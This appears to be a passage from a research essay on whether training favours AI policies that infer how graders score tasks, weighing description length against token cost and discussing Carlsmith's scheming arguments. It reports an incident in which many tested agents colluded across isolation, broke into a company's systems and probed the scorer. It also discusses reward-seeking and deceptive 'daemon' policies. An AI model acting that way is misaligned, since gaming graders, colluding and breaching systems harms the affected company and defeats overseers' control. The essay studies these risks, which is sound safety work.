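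Pretraining may also supply habits. A pretrained model has seen many programmers add a check for a missing value, so reinforcement learning may only have to make this habit more likely. If heuristics took 50 bits per environment instead of 500, and only score inference were supplied, they would stay shortest for up to 1,001 environments instead of 100.

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can substantially improve a pretrained network's scores by training very few bits. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a language model of about 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, 208 bits in total, which adjust the frozen weights through fixed random matrices. The model then averaged 50.1 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported averages of 40.3 per cent for the original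 model and 55.2 per cent after training all its parameters. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the model with 13 trained numbers reached 91 per cent. It is unclear how much of this came from training, because Morris and colleagues give the original model's score as 76 per cent in one place and 88 per cent in another. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that the model already had the knowledge, and training only changed its style, for example by making it write longer answers.

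The effect also appears outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. For each domain they trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, then trained a much smaller update to imitate it and rounded the update's numbers. The compressed models kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' performance, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Working backwards from the length penalty in their formula gives a rough size of several thousand bits per domain.

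These lengths are conditional on the base model, because the updates can't be used without it. They suggest that 50,000 bits is far too many to count for a planner when the policy starts from a capable language model, and that the last row of the table is closer to current practice than the first. They don't show which goal, if any, the updates installed. They also show only that short updates exist. Zhu and colleagues got weaker results when they applied reinforcement learning directly to the small update, and ordinary training runs don't limit the update's size in this way.

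### Can such a small saving matter?

Carlsmith made two estimates of how much a network could save by having a simpler goal. He compared a goal that could motivate scheming with goals such as honesty or reward, and each of his models had a single goal.

Carlsmith's first estimate leaves out what the network has already learned. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so a goal that needs no such concept would save at most about a millionth of the network. A particular concept could take more than the average. Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative.

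His second estimate counts only the pointer. If the network has 2^50 (about a million billion) concepts that could become goals, each can have its own 50-bit label, so a typical pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

A goal list needs a separate pointer for each environment, so the bits it needs grow with the number of environments. At 50 bits per pointer, a million environments need 5 × 10^7 bits. At one bit per parameter, that is 0.005 per cent of the trillion parameters. Even the heuristic table from the worked example, at 500 bits per environment, would take only 0.05 per cent.

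One bit per parameter is a rough estimate, and measurements differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that well-trained models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which has no general patterns to learn, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But a similar experiment on small networks in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only 0.78. Across these measurements, the goal list for a million environments takes up between 0.0014 and 0.0064 per cent of the network, so the choice of estimate hardly affects the argument.

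Whether such a saving matters depends on why short policies would have an advantage. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler policy frees parameters for other work that increases reward. If that is the reason, the value of the saving depends on the share of the network it frees. Freeing 0.005 per cent of a large model would probably improve its scores too little to detect, so the compactness argument would be very weak.

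The answer changes if training selects policies roughly in proportion to 2^−K, so that each extra bit halves a policy's chances. The absolute number of bits then matters, whatever the size of the network. A policy 50 bits shorter than another would be about 10^15 times as likely. Hubinger uses these terms to ask how many bits "underwater" alignment is, meaning how strongly training favours a deceptive model over a good one. He thought developers might overcome a gap of 10 bits with a fairly simple method, while a gap of 10,000 might force them to redesign training. Whether gradient descent prefers short policies this strongly is an empirical question. Zhu and colleagues also use the weighting 2^−K, but only to calculate a guarantee that holds however the update came about, so their results aren't evidence that training has this preference.

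Bits might be scarce even in a network with plenty of room, because a policy has to learn its goals from rewards, and rewards carry little information. As the 13-parameter paper points out, k attempts at a task with a pass-or-fail grader provide at most k bits. Singling out one goal among 2^50 takes 50 bits, so it would require at least 50 attempts, and usually many more. If a run makes only eight attempts in each environment, the rewards from one environment can't provide enough information. The 100,000 bits for score inference can be learned from rewards in every environment in the run, whereas a separate goal has to be learned from the environments where it applies.

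This scarcity is a problem for a long list of arbitrary goals, but much less of one for goals that the task itself suggests. A bug report already makes "fix this bug" far more likely than almost all of the 2^50 possible goals, so a few rewards may be enough to confirm it. A goal generator uses such cues from the task in every environment, so it can do well with little reward information and without working out what the grader scores.

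## Estimate what it costs to work out how a task is scored

The bit count leaves out the computation a policy uses each time it acts. A policy with a success goal needs extra computation mainly to work out how the task is scored. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on how much evidence the task contains about its scoring and on whether training penalises extra computation.

### Layers, tokens and actions

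A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers for each token. If the model can work out how a task is scored within one pass, doing so takes no extra time, because every layer runs anyway. But it uses some of the layers' capacity, and the stack limits how many steps the model can take in sequence. A model could probably get from "this is a coding task" to "tests decide the score" in one pass, but perhaps not to a list of the cases those tests check.

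Longer chains of inference need reasoning tokens, because each token the model writes starts another pass that can build on earlier results. If the evidence isn't in the text, the model has to act, for example by opening the test folder, running the program or searching for essays marked by the same judge. Every action takes tokens to write and a turn to carry out, and its output fills part of the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.

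### Who charges, and when it is free

Layers have no price of their own. Score inference within a pass costs something only if it displaces computation that the task needs.

Developers often penalize a model for each token it uses. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which a correct answer earns 1 minus a small amount for each token and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length.

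Other schemes allow some tokens for free. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters on about 1,500 software tasks with hidden tests. From the third of five rounds of training, a successful attempt of n tokens earned

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & n > N \end{cases}$$

where N is the free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. They added it because the agent's reasoning kept getting longer, which made training more expensive. The count includes reasoning, other text and commands but not the output of tools, so reading a long log costs nothing by this measure. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), the length penalty is also zero up to a threshold, then grows steadily to a maximum.

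The length penalty can also vary. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a target for the average length of responses and adjusts the penalty during training to keep the model near that target. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme that penalizes length more on tasks the model usually solves and less on tasks it usually fails. Working out how a task is scored would then be penalized least on hard tasks.

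A token limit doesn't affect an attempt's reward until the attempt reaches it, and then the attempt can lose the whole reward. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses a limit as its length penalty and cut output by over 70 per cent. Suppose spending 1,000 tokens on working out how a task is scored makes 3 in every 100 attempts run out of tokens when they would otherwise have succeeded. This lowers the reward by 0.03 on average. Kim and colleagues give half the reward to a correct solution that hits a limit, which would halve this loss.

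*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model a single token budget for a series of problems. Extra reasoning on one problem carries no penalty unless it leaves a later problem unanswered, in which case the model loses its chance to score on that later problem. Limits on time and turns work in much the same way, since a policy that uses twenty turns to probe the grader has twenty fewer for the repair.

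Working out how a task is scored doesn't lower a model's reward when tokens carry no penalty and the limit is far away. Models do use extra tokens under these conditions. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), training without an explicit penalty produced reasoning 64 per cent longer on average than the paper's own method, which penalises unneeded steps.

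Leaving tokens unpenalized can do harm, though. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) found that removing the length penalty from a 4-billion-parameter model made its reasoning 40 per cent longer, and about a third of its attempts then hit the token limit. Accuracy still rose, so the benefit of longer reasoning outweighed the loss from attempts that hit the limit.

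### The break-even rule

Suppose score inference takes k extra tokens and each token costs c. If Δ is the amount by which it raises the expected score, it pays only when

$$\Delta > ck$$

With k = 1,000 and c = 0.00002, the gain must exceed 0.02. On a pass-or-fail task, the inference has to turn more than one failure in fifty into a success. If the policy would have passed anyway, the inference only lowers its net score.

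This rule assumes that every attempt pays for its tokens. Under the scheme that Peng and colleagues describe, only correct answers pay, so the rule changes. If the policy succeeds with probability p₀ without score inference and p₁ with it, and the rest of its work takes n tokens, inference pays when

$$p_1\,[1 - c(n+k)] > p_0\,[1 - cn]$$

With n = 5,000 and the other numbers unchanged, a policy that succeeds half the time needs a gain of about 0.011, while one that succeeds one time in ten needs only about 0.002. Score inference therefore needs only a small gain to be worthwhile on tasks that the policy mostly fails, because most of its attempts are never penalized for the tokens.

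Because the penalty is logarithmic, extra tokens add less to it when an attempt is already long. With α = 0.1 and a free allowance of 2,000 tokens (both figures are made up), going from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens adds about 0.041 to the penalty, while going from 20,000 to 21,000 adds about 0.005. So the same inference could easily be worth its tokens in a long repair but not in a short essay task.

Training can also magnify a small penalty on length. Many algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and divide the differences in reward by the spread of the rewards. If every attempt succeeds, the rewards differ only because of length, so the division makes even a tiny penalty matter. Kim and colleagues avoid this by discarding groups in which all the attempts succeed or all fail.

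Training can also remove reasoning that is worth the tokens it uses. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a model trained with a plain length penalty used 4,747 tokens on average, compared with 6,061 without the penalty, and its accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks was 64.6 per cent instead of 68.1. On GSM8K, the easiest of the four, it used 421 tokens instead of 1,921, and its accuracy was 76.1 per cent instead of 85.1. The two runs also used somewhat different training algorithms. A length penalty could likewise suppress reasoning about how a task is scored, even on tasks where that reasoning would be worth the tokens.

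### Cheap and expensive graders

Score inference takes more or fewer tokens depending on what the task reveals. The token counts below are invented, and the last column applies the simple rule with c = 0.00002.

| Environment | What the task reveals about its grader | Tokens for score inference | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a video game | The rules say that the counter on screen is the score | 20 | 0.0004 |
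| Repair a faulty program | A bug report and a few visible tests, but not the tests that count | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Write an essay on a set question | Ten essays with marks from this judge, and every task has a different judge | 10,000 | 0.2 |

The order would change if the tasks gave different information about their scoring. If an essay question comes with the marking guide, working out how it is scored takes as few tokens as it does for the game. A game that awards hidden points for style could take as many tokens as the essay. If an essay task gives no information about its judge, the policy can do no better than write for the typical judge, however many tokens it uses.

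One of Kim and colleagues' tasks shows how much a clear description can help. They wrote three descriptions of the same programming problem, which was to find the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data, and used the same hidden tests for each. When the description left out whether the endpoints count and how to measure width, none of the agent's attempts passed. When it included these details, half passed. A third description identified the faulty part of the program and gave an input that made it fail, and every attempt passed. Knowledge of the grader doesn't fully explain this last result, because the description also showed the agent where to look.

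A gain of 0.5 would justify up to 25,000 tokens of inference at the rate above. But the agent never recovered the missing details by itself, so it either couldn't infer them or didn't try hard enough.

This example also shows that a success goal accounts for only some of the tokens spent. A policy with the goal "make the tests pass" needs information about the endpoints just as much, and so does one whose only goal is to fix the bug, if the tests match what the user wants. In ordinary coding tasks, the extra inference may amount to little more than "hidden tests decide the score", which takes few tokens. It takes many when the grader rewards something that the request doesn't suggest, such as confident claims in an essay. In the break-even rule, k should therefore count only the tokens that the success goal adds to those needed to understand the task.

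### Work it out once and reuse it

A policy needn't work out the scoring again before every action. In a repair that takes a hundred turns, it can write "hidden tests probably check leap years" at the start and refer back to that note. If it can keep notes between tasks, it can reuse the conclusion in later tasks. Training can also store the conclusion in the weights.

Suppose a policy has a stored answer for how coding tasks are scored, and the actual grader differs from it in one task out of fifty. Acting on the stored answer in that task loses 0.5 of the score, so correcting the error gains 0.01 per task on average. Full inference uses 1,000 tokens, worth 0.02 of the score, so doing it in every task loses more than it gains. But if the policy uses 10 tokens in each task to check for signs of an unusual grader, and 1,000 more only when it finds them, it uses 30 tokens per task on average.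 Those are worth 0.0006, far less than the 0.01 gained.

The calculation assumes that a short check detects every unusual grader. A grader log in the folder would be easy to notice, but a change in an essay judge's preferences might leave no sign.

Reuse also makes the candidates harder to tell apart, because a stored conclusion such as "in coding tasks, make the tests pass" is itself a task-specific goal. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion may take up the same kind of space in the network as a goal, and that once it produces good behaviour, training might fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it. A policy could start with a success goal, store what it infers to save computation, and end up with a goal list. It keeps its success goal only if it still revises the stored conclusions when there is evidence of a different grader.

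### Carlsmith's speed argument

Carlsmith's own argument about runtime computation concerns schemers. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It also has to keep checking whether it is time to escape human control, and hide any sabotage of its work in the meantime. Other models can use this computation for the task.

To estimate how much computation the extra reasoning takes, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to do well in training takes ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He estimated that a simpler goal could save at most about 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He has no formal measure that combines length and time, so he compares the two percentages directly and judges that the extra reasoning matters more.

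He calls the calculation initial and hazy. It might not apply to models that can reason about the grader in parallel with the task, or remember the decision instead of making it again. He also thinks both effects could be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices such as when to stop training.

The argument can be extended to score inference. Schemers and models that want reward for its own sake both have to work out what the grader rewards, so this work doesn't distinguish between them. It does distinguish a success goal from task-specific goals. If score inference took ten steps within one pass, it would use the same 0.1 per cent. The share varies much more when the model writes out its reasoning. A thousand tokens of score inference are 5 per cent of a 20,000-token repair but two-thirds of the total for an answer that otherwise takes 500 tokens. With the stored answer and the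 short check, the average falls to 0.15 per cent of the repair.

Carlsmith also considers a more speculative disadvantage of a general success goal. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one for money at the end and the other because he loves stacking bricks. He would bet on the second, who may have tastes and rules of thumb about bricks that are hard to replace by reasoning from a distant aim. Task-specific goals might give a policy a similar advantage. But a policy with a success goal can also learn good habits for each task, and Carlsmith puts little weight on the argument.

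### The older argument from evolution

The reply that general goals take too much work to apply has a precedent in evolutionary psychology. Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argued in *Origins of domain specificity* that a human mind made only of general-purpose mechanisms couldn't have evolved, because it couldn't work out which actions promote fitness. They concluded that people must have many specialised mechanisms, for choosing food, finding mates, helping relatives and so on. Vervet monkeys, for example, benefit from having separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Each predator requires a different escape, so a single general alarm would leave the listeners unsure what to do.

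One of their reasons is that what counts as a mistake differs between areas of life. People should avoid their relatives when choosing a mate but not when someone needs help, so a lesson from one area can be harmful in the other. Graders differ too, so a lesson about essays may be useless in a game. But a language model doesn't have to carry the lesson over when it can learn what counts as a mistake from the task's instructions, such as a statement that the fastest program wins.

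They also argued that nobody can observe the effects of an action on fitness within one lifetime. Their example is Hamilton's rule, by which natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$C < rB$$

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related. A person who looks at her brother can't see how much help the rule recommends, and she can't see afterwards whether she gave the right amount. Her family won't teach her either, because her brother's genes do best if she helps more than hers would favour. Natural selection can find the right amount because it compares the results of different designs over millions of lives.

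The analogy works well for an essay judge whose tastes the task doesn't reveal, because only training can compare the marks of many essays. It fails for graders that the model can read about or test. The model has already learned a lot about exams and software tests from pretraining, and a coding agent can run the visible tests and see the results immediately. Instructions are also rarely written to mislead, although they can omit or misstate what the grader checks.

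Cosmides and Tooby's remaining reason is that a system with no built-in knowledge would have to consider every possible action, and the number of possibilities grows too fast. A pretrained model can combine a success goal with what it already knows about code, essays and games. Cosmides and Tooby also allow for general mechanisms that work alongside specialised ones, so their argument counts against a mind with only a general goal but doesn't rule out a success goal in a network that has many specialised skills.

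### Very high spending on a grader

Agents sometimes put far more effort into working out how a grader scores than estimated here. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

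Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Honest work on such a task earns nothing, so finding another way to pass could raise the score from 0 to 1. If each token is valued at 0.00002 points, that gain would justify using up to 50,000 tokens to work out how the task is scored, provided success was certain. Agents that share their findings can split this work.

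The agents' inference was also wrong. They had already found how to produce the answers the tasks required, but they believed, based on a published paper about the test, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so much of the agents' effort went into getting around something that didn't exist. An inference can therefore take a lot of effort and leave the policy with a less accurate picture of the grader than a simple guess would have.

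The incident is strong evidence that some agents reason at length about their graders when ordinary work can't succeed, but weaker evidence that each agent aimed to maximise its own score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and METR found a general inclination to help their peers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the records. Their work didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the case can't show whether training had made such reasoning take little effort.

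## Put length and running cost on one scale

The candidates rank differently by bits of description than by tokens of computation. To combine the two counts, we need an exchange rate that sets how many bits one token equals. The rate we choose can change which candidate has the lowest total.

The worked example uses 20,000 environments, slightly above the number at which the success goal becomes the shortest candidate. The lengths come from the formulas in the bit count, but the token counts are invented. The example also assumes that all four candidates earn the same score.

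| Candidate | Length in bits | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic table | 10,000,000 | 200 |
| Goal list | 1,050,000 | 1,000 |
| Goal generator | 170,000 | 1,000 |
| Success goal | 150,050 | 2,000 |

The goal list uses as many tokens as the generator and needs 880,000 more bits, so no exchange rate between bits and tokens can give it the lowest total. Among the other three candidates, a shorter one always uses more tokens.

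### Levin's measure

Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, defined a measure that adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. For an output x,

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p, x) \,\}$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to produce x. (Levin used natural logarithms, but base two gives an answer in bits.)

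The logarithm comes from searching for a program by brute force. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes a search that runs every possible program side by side and gives each program of length l a fraction 2^−l of the computing time. A program that needs t steps finishes after about 2^l × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that is l + log t. One extra bit of length doubles the search time, and so does doubling the running time. Levin showed that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but according to the guide that constant is far too large for practical use.

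This exchange rate suits someone who has to find a program and run it once. A trained policy runs in every episode, and gradient descent doesn't find it by trying all programs, so the reason for using a logarithm doesn't apply to training. The measure also gives running time almost no weight. Going from 200 tokens to 2,000 adds 3.3 bits, while a single pointer to a goal takes 50 bits.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

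Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is a probability distribution that gives low probability to outputs that take long to compute. His account in *The New AI* starts from the postulate that the outputs no method can compute within time t have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t.

That sounds much harsher on slow programs than Levin's measure, but it isn't. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, the speed prior equals

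$$S(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p, x)}$$

where the sum runs over all programs that produce x. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, while adding one bit to its length cuts its weight to a quarter. So, despite the name, the speed prior gives length twice as much weight relative to time as Levin's measure does. Filan and colleagues also proposed a variant that replaces 2|p| with |p|, which restores Levin's rate.

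The name makes more sense for very long outputs. As the output grows, running times grow but program lengths don't, so programs that are slower by an ever-growing factor eventually contribute almost nothing. Training episodes are far too short to reach this point. With 2,000 tokens per episode, the success goal easily beats the generator on Levin's measure, and would lose only if it used about 2^19,950 times as many tokens as the generator.

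People who work on AI safety often use "speed prior" more loosely. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a 2022 forum post, applies the term to a family of measures based on programs or circuits, with time measured as either the average or the maximum over inputs. It notes that most of them have a setting that balances speed against simplicity. An argument that some speed prior favours a particular kind of policy is therefore weak without a stated setting and a reason for choosing it.

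### Circuit size

Counting the gates in a circuit avoids having to choose an exchange rate between length and running time. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so each gate acts once per input. Each repetition of a step needs its own gates, and so does each entry in a large table, even if the current task uses only one entry. Circuit size therefore includes both length and time. *Musings on the Speed Prior* presents this as the main attraction of circuit size, although nobody has shown that the resulting balance between the two is useful.

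In 2018 Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a part with its own goal that solves the problem only as a means to that goal. He suspected that it couldn't, because a daemon has to compute whether it should do the task well, and a smaller circuit could simply assume that it should. The same reasoning counts against a success goal. A circuit with that goal has to derive in every coding task that hidden tests decide the score, and a circuit with that conclusion built in can skip those steps.

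Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, compared this with evolution, which gave humans subgoals such as eating tasty food instead of the goal of fitness. Dai expected a minimal circuit for the same job to also aim directly at such subgoals, even where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed with the basic point, but said his argument could only plausibly rule out a part that solves the problem as a means to something else, not one that pursues useful subgoals.

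So circuit size seems to favour task-specific goals, but the number of tasks matters here too. A lookup table needs more gates for each new task, just as it needs more bits. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that with enough tasks, a circuit that learns each task as it comes up is smaller than a lookup table. Score inference is this kind of learning, so very diverse training could favour a success goal even when measured by circuit size.

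A commenter on that post doubted that the smallest circuit would learn anything on the spot. It could instead use nested conditions to identify the task and then run the best method for it, built from shared heuristics. The reply was that some families of tasks are too varied for this. For example, a general method that follows the slope downhill is hard to beat at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. Graders could be varied in this way or not. Nested conditions should be enough if a training run has a dozen grader formats, but a general method has the advantage if each grader rewards something unpredictable that the task reveals.

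### A limit instead of a price

A recent proposal puts no price on time and sets a limit instead. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, wanted to measure how much an observer with limited computation can learn from data. They consider only programs that finish within a time limit T, and pick the program P that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

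This is again the sum from minimum description length, the length of the program plus the average length of the data X when encoded with it. The length of the program that minimizes this sum is the data's epiplexity, which represents the structure the observer can extract. The average length of the data encoded with that program covers whatever still looks random to the observer.

To apply this to policies, let X be the high-scoring actions in the 20,000 environments. With a limit of 2,000 tokens or more, the success goal is the shortest policy allowed. With a limit between 1,000 and 1,999, the success goal is excluded and the generator is the shortest one left. From 200 to 999, only the heuristic table is left. A policy that exceeds the limit by one token is excluded, however short it is. The limit holds for every input, so a policy can't exceed it on a few difficult graders and make up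 for it by using fewer tokens elsewhere.

Finzi and colleagues give examples in which an observer with less computation has to store more. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computation could predict the grid by running the rules, but a limited one does better by learning the kinds of moving shapes that the rules produce. Similarly, a short description of how developers trained an essay judge may be enough to determine its preferences, but a policy that can't simulate that training has to store the preferences one by one.

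Their most extreme example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string has a short description, but if the generator is secure, no observer limited to polynomial time can tell the string from pure noise, so the short description doesn't help such an observer.

Epiplexity could help with the bit count, but it can't directly settle the question because it measures how much structure a program contains, not which goal it pursues. Finzi and colleagues estimate it from training curves, in the simplest case as the area between a model's prediction-error curve and the error's final level. They also define a version conditional on an existing model, which could in principle measure what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained network, though they leave that for later work. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that the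 usual ways of estimating epiplexity don't give a low-compute signal for each batch of data, so developers can't easily train a model to minimise it.

### The example at different prices

The simplest exchange rate is a linear one, in which every token is worth λ bits. A candidate with length L that uses T tokens per episode then has a total cost of

$$L + \lambda T$$

The table gives the total for each candidate under several measures, with the lowest in bold.

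| Measure | Heuristic table | Goal list | Goal generator | Success goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's measure | 10,000,008 | 1,050,010 | 170,010 | **150,061** |
| Speed prior | 20,000,008 | 2,100,010 | 340,010 | **300,111** |
| Linear, 10 bits per token | 10,002,000 | 1,060,000 | 180,000 | **170,050** |
| Linear, 100 bits per token | 10,020,000 | 1,150,000 | **270,000** | 350,050 |
| Linear, 20,000 bits per token | **14,000,000** | 21,050,000 | 20,170,000 | 40,150,050 |
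| Rough circuit size, in gates | 2,000,000,000 | 1,050,000,000 | **170,000,000** | 300,100,000 |

If each token used at run time adds a fixed number of bits to the length, the success goal has the lowest total when that number is below 19.95. The generator has the lowest total from there to 12,287.5, and the heuristic table has the lowest above that.

The circuit row assumes one gate per stored bit and a complete copy of the policy for every token, so it multiplies length by the number of tokens. A real minimal circuit would share work between the copies. Nobody knows how much each candidate could share, so this row is the least reliable in the table.

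Some of these results would hold with different numbers. Under Levin's measure, running time hardly matters, because any realistic difference in tokens comes to a few bits. With a linear penalty on tokens, raising λ can change the winner only to a candidate that uses fewer tokens. A candidate that is both longer and slower than another scores worse whatever the value of λ.

The thresholds themselves depend entirely on the invented figures. For N environments, the price at which the success goal and the generator tie is

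$$\lambda^* = \frac{5N - 80{,}050}{1{,}000}$$

At 100,000 environments, the break-even rate rises to about 420 bits per token. Below 16,010 environments, the generator takes fewer bits to describe, so the success goal loses no matter how many bits each token counts for. If pretraining has already supplied the planner, the generator and score inference, the two approaches tie at 99.95 bits per token for 20,000 environments.

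A mixture can have a lower total than any of the pure candidates. Suppose a policy with a success goal also stores a specific goal for one environment. This takes about 100 bits, half for the goal and half for recognising the environment, and saves 1,000 tokens each time that environment comes up. If all 20,000 environments are equally common, the average saving is 0.05 tokens per episode, so storing the goal is worthwhile only if we weight time at more than 2,000 bits per token. If the environment accounts for a tenth of all episodes, the average saving is 100 tokens and the threshold falls to 1 bit per token. So over most of the range where the success goal ranks first in the table, adding stored goals for the most common tasks would lower the total further. This holds only if we measure time as an average, because a stored goal doesn't shorten the longest episode.

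### Which price resembles training?

Developers choose the number of parameters before reinforcement learning begins. Leaving some of them unused doesn't make the network smaller or faster, so the score doesn't directly penalise the policy's length. The number of layers and the amount of text the model can take in at once are the kind of limits Finzi and colleagues use. The reward may penalise every token, only those beyond a set allowance, or none.

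To convert a token penalty into bits, we need to know how much each unused bit adds to the score. Suppose that each parameter holds one bit and that freeing 1 per cent of a network with 4 billion parameters would raise the average score by 0.01. Each freed bit then adds 2.5 × 10^−10 to the score. At the penalty of 0.00002 per token used earlier for the break-even rule, one token is equivalent to 80,000 bits, far above the 12,287.5 at which the heuristic table becomes the better choice. Compared with the generator, the success goal uses 1,000 more tokens, which lowers the score by 0.02, and saves 19,950 bits, which raises it by about 0.000005.

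If tokens have no penalty and no limit is near, using more of them doesn't lower the score, and the success goal is ahead by only that same 0.000005.

A logarithmic penalty doesn't necessarily favour the success goal either. Kim and colleagues trained a coding agent with a logarithmic penalty on length above a free allowance. With an illustrative strength of 0.1, doubling the tokens beyond the allowance lowers the score by about 0.07. At the value per bit assumed above, that equals roughly 280 million bits, whereas Levin's measure adds one bit per doubling. The success goal wins under Levin's measure because a doubling adds so little, and it would lose to the generator if a doubling added more than 19,950 bits.

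A developer who could resize the network to save computation would also give tokens a high weight. Running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by the rule of thumb that Finzi and colleagues use. One more token through a network of 4 billion parameters therefore takes 8 billion operations, while one more parameter adds only 2,000 operations to an episode of 1,000 tokens, so a token adds as much computation as 4 million parameters. *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes a similar point about the human brain, which has plenty of memory but computes slowly in sequence, so it can store habits more easily than it can work through long chains of reasoning.

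These estimates, in which a token is worth many bits, assume that short policies have an advantage only because they leave parameters free for other work. If gradient descent favors short policies for some other reason, each bit is worth more, so a token is worth fewer bits. Carlsmith makes the same distinction for speed, which could matter because extra reasoning lowers reward or because training favors fast policies regardless of reward.

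### Count both costs for every candidate

A common mistake is to count only length for one candidate and only time for the other. Someone who favours the success goal may compare its 50-bit pointer with the million bits in a list of goals, leaving out the 100,000 bits of score inference and the 1,000 extra tokens per episode that the success goal also needs. Someone who favours heuristics may point out that they act almost at once while the success goal needs 2,000 tokens, leaving out the ten million bits in the heuristics' table. All these figures are correct for the example, but neither comparison shows which candidate has the lower combined total of length and running time.

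Score inference counts toward both length and running cost, because the network has to store the procedure and also spend tokens each time it runs it. These are separate quantities, but it would be double counting to include the bits for a stored conclusion, such as "make the tests pass", and also the tokens for inferring that conclusion again in the same task.

Carlsmith's comparison of schemers with other models leaves out any parameters that a schemer's extra reasoning may need. Including them would only strengthen his conclusion that schemers are at a disadvantage. His exchange rate between parameters and sequential steps is weaker. With a trillion parameters and 10,000 steps, comparing his two percentages directly makes one step equivalent to 100 million parameters. He gives no separate argument for that rate, and he invites readers who know more about this tradeoff to improve on it.

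## Ask whether training favours the cheaper candidate

Gradient descent starts from one set of weights and changes them a little at a time, in directions that raise the score. It doesn't compare finished policies and keep the shortest, so a short policy has an advantage only if its shortness raises the score or if gradient descent reaches short policies more easily from the starting weights.

### Two reasons to expect short policies

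Shortness can raise the score by freeing parameters for other work, but in a large network this effect is probably too small to matter. Training might also favour simplicity because of the network's initial weights. If a network with random weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, training starts with a bias towards simple functions, even when the network has parameters to spare. Carlsmith treats this as a separate criterion from reward because the bias exists before training starts to optimise for reward.

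A theoretical result called the Levin bound seems to guarantee such a leaning. If P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, then

$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + c}$$

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f and c is a constant. Carlsmith suspected that this says very little. For any way of drawing random weights, we can devise a code that gives short names to the functions that come up often, and those functions then count as simple by construction. He found experiments that measure simplicity in some independent way more informative.

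He also doubted that networks' preference for simple functions carries over to goals. That preference may work well because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. A policy's goal doesn't describe a pattern in the world, so a simple goal isn't more likely to be correct.

### What random networks compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the bias towards simple functions in small networks. Each network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer, so there were 128 possible combinations of inputs and about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times, recorded which function the network computed each time, and measured how far a standard compression method could shorten that function's list of 128 answers. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its compressed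 length grew.

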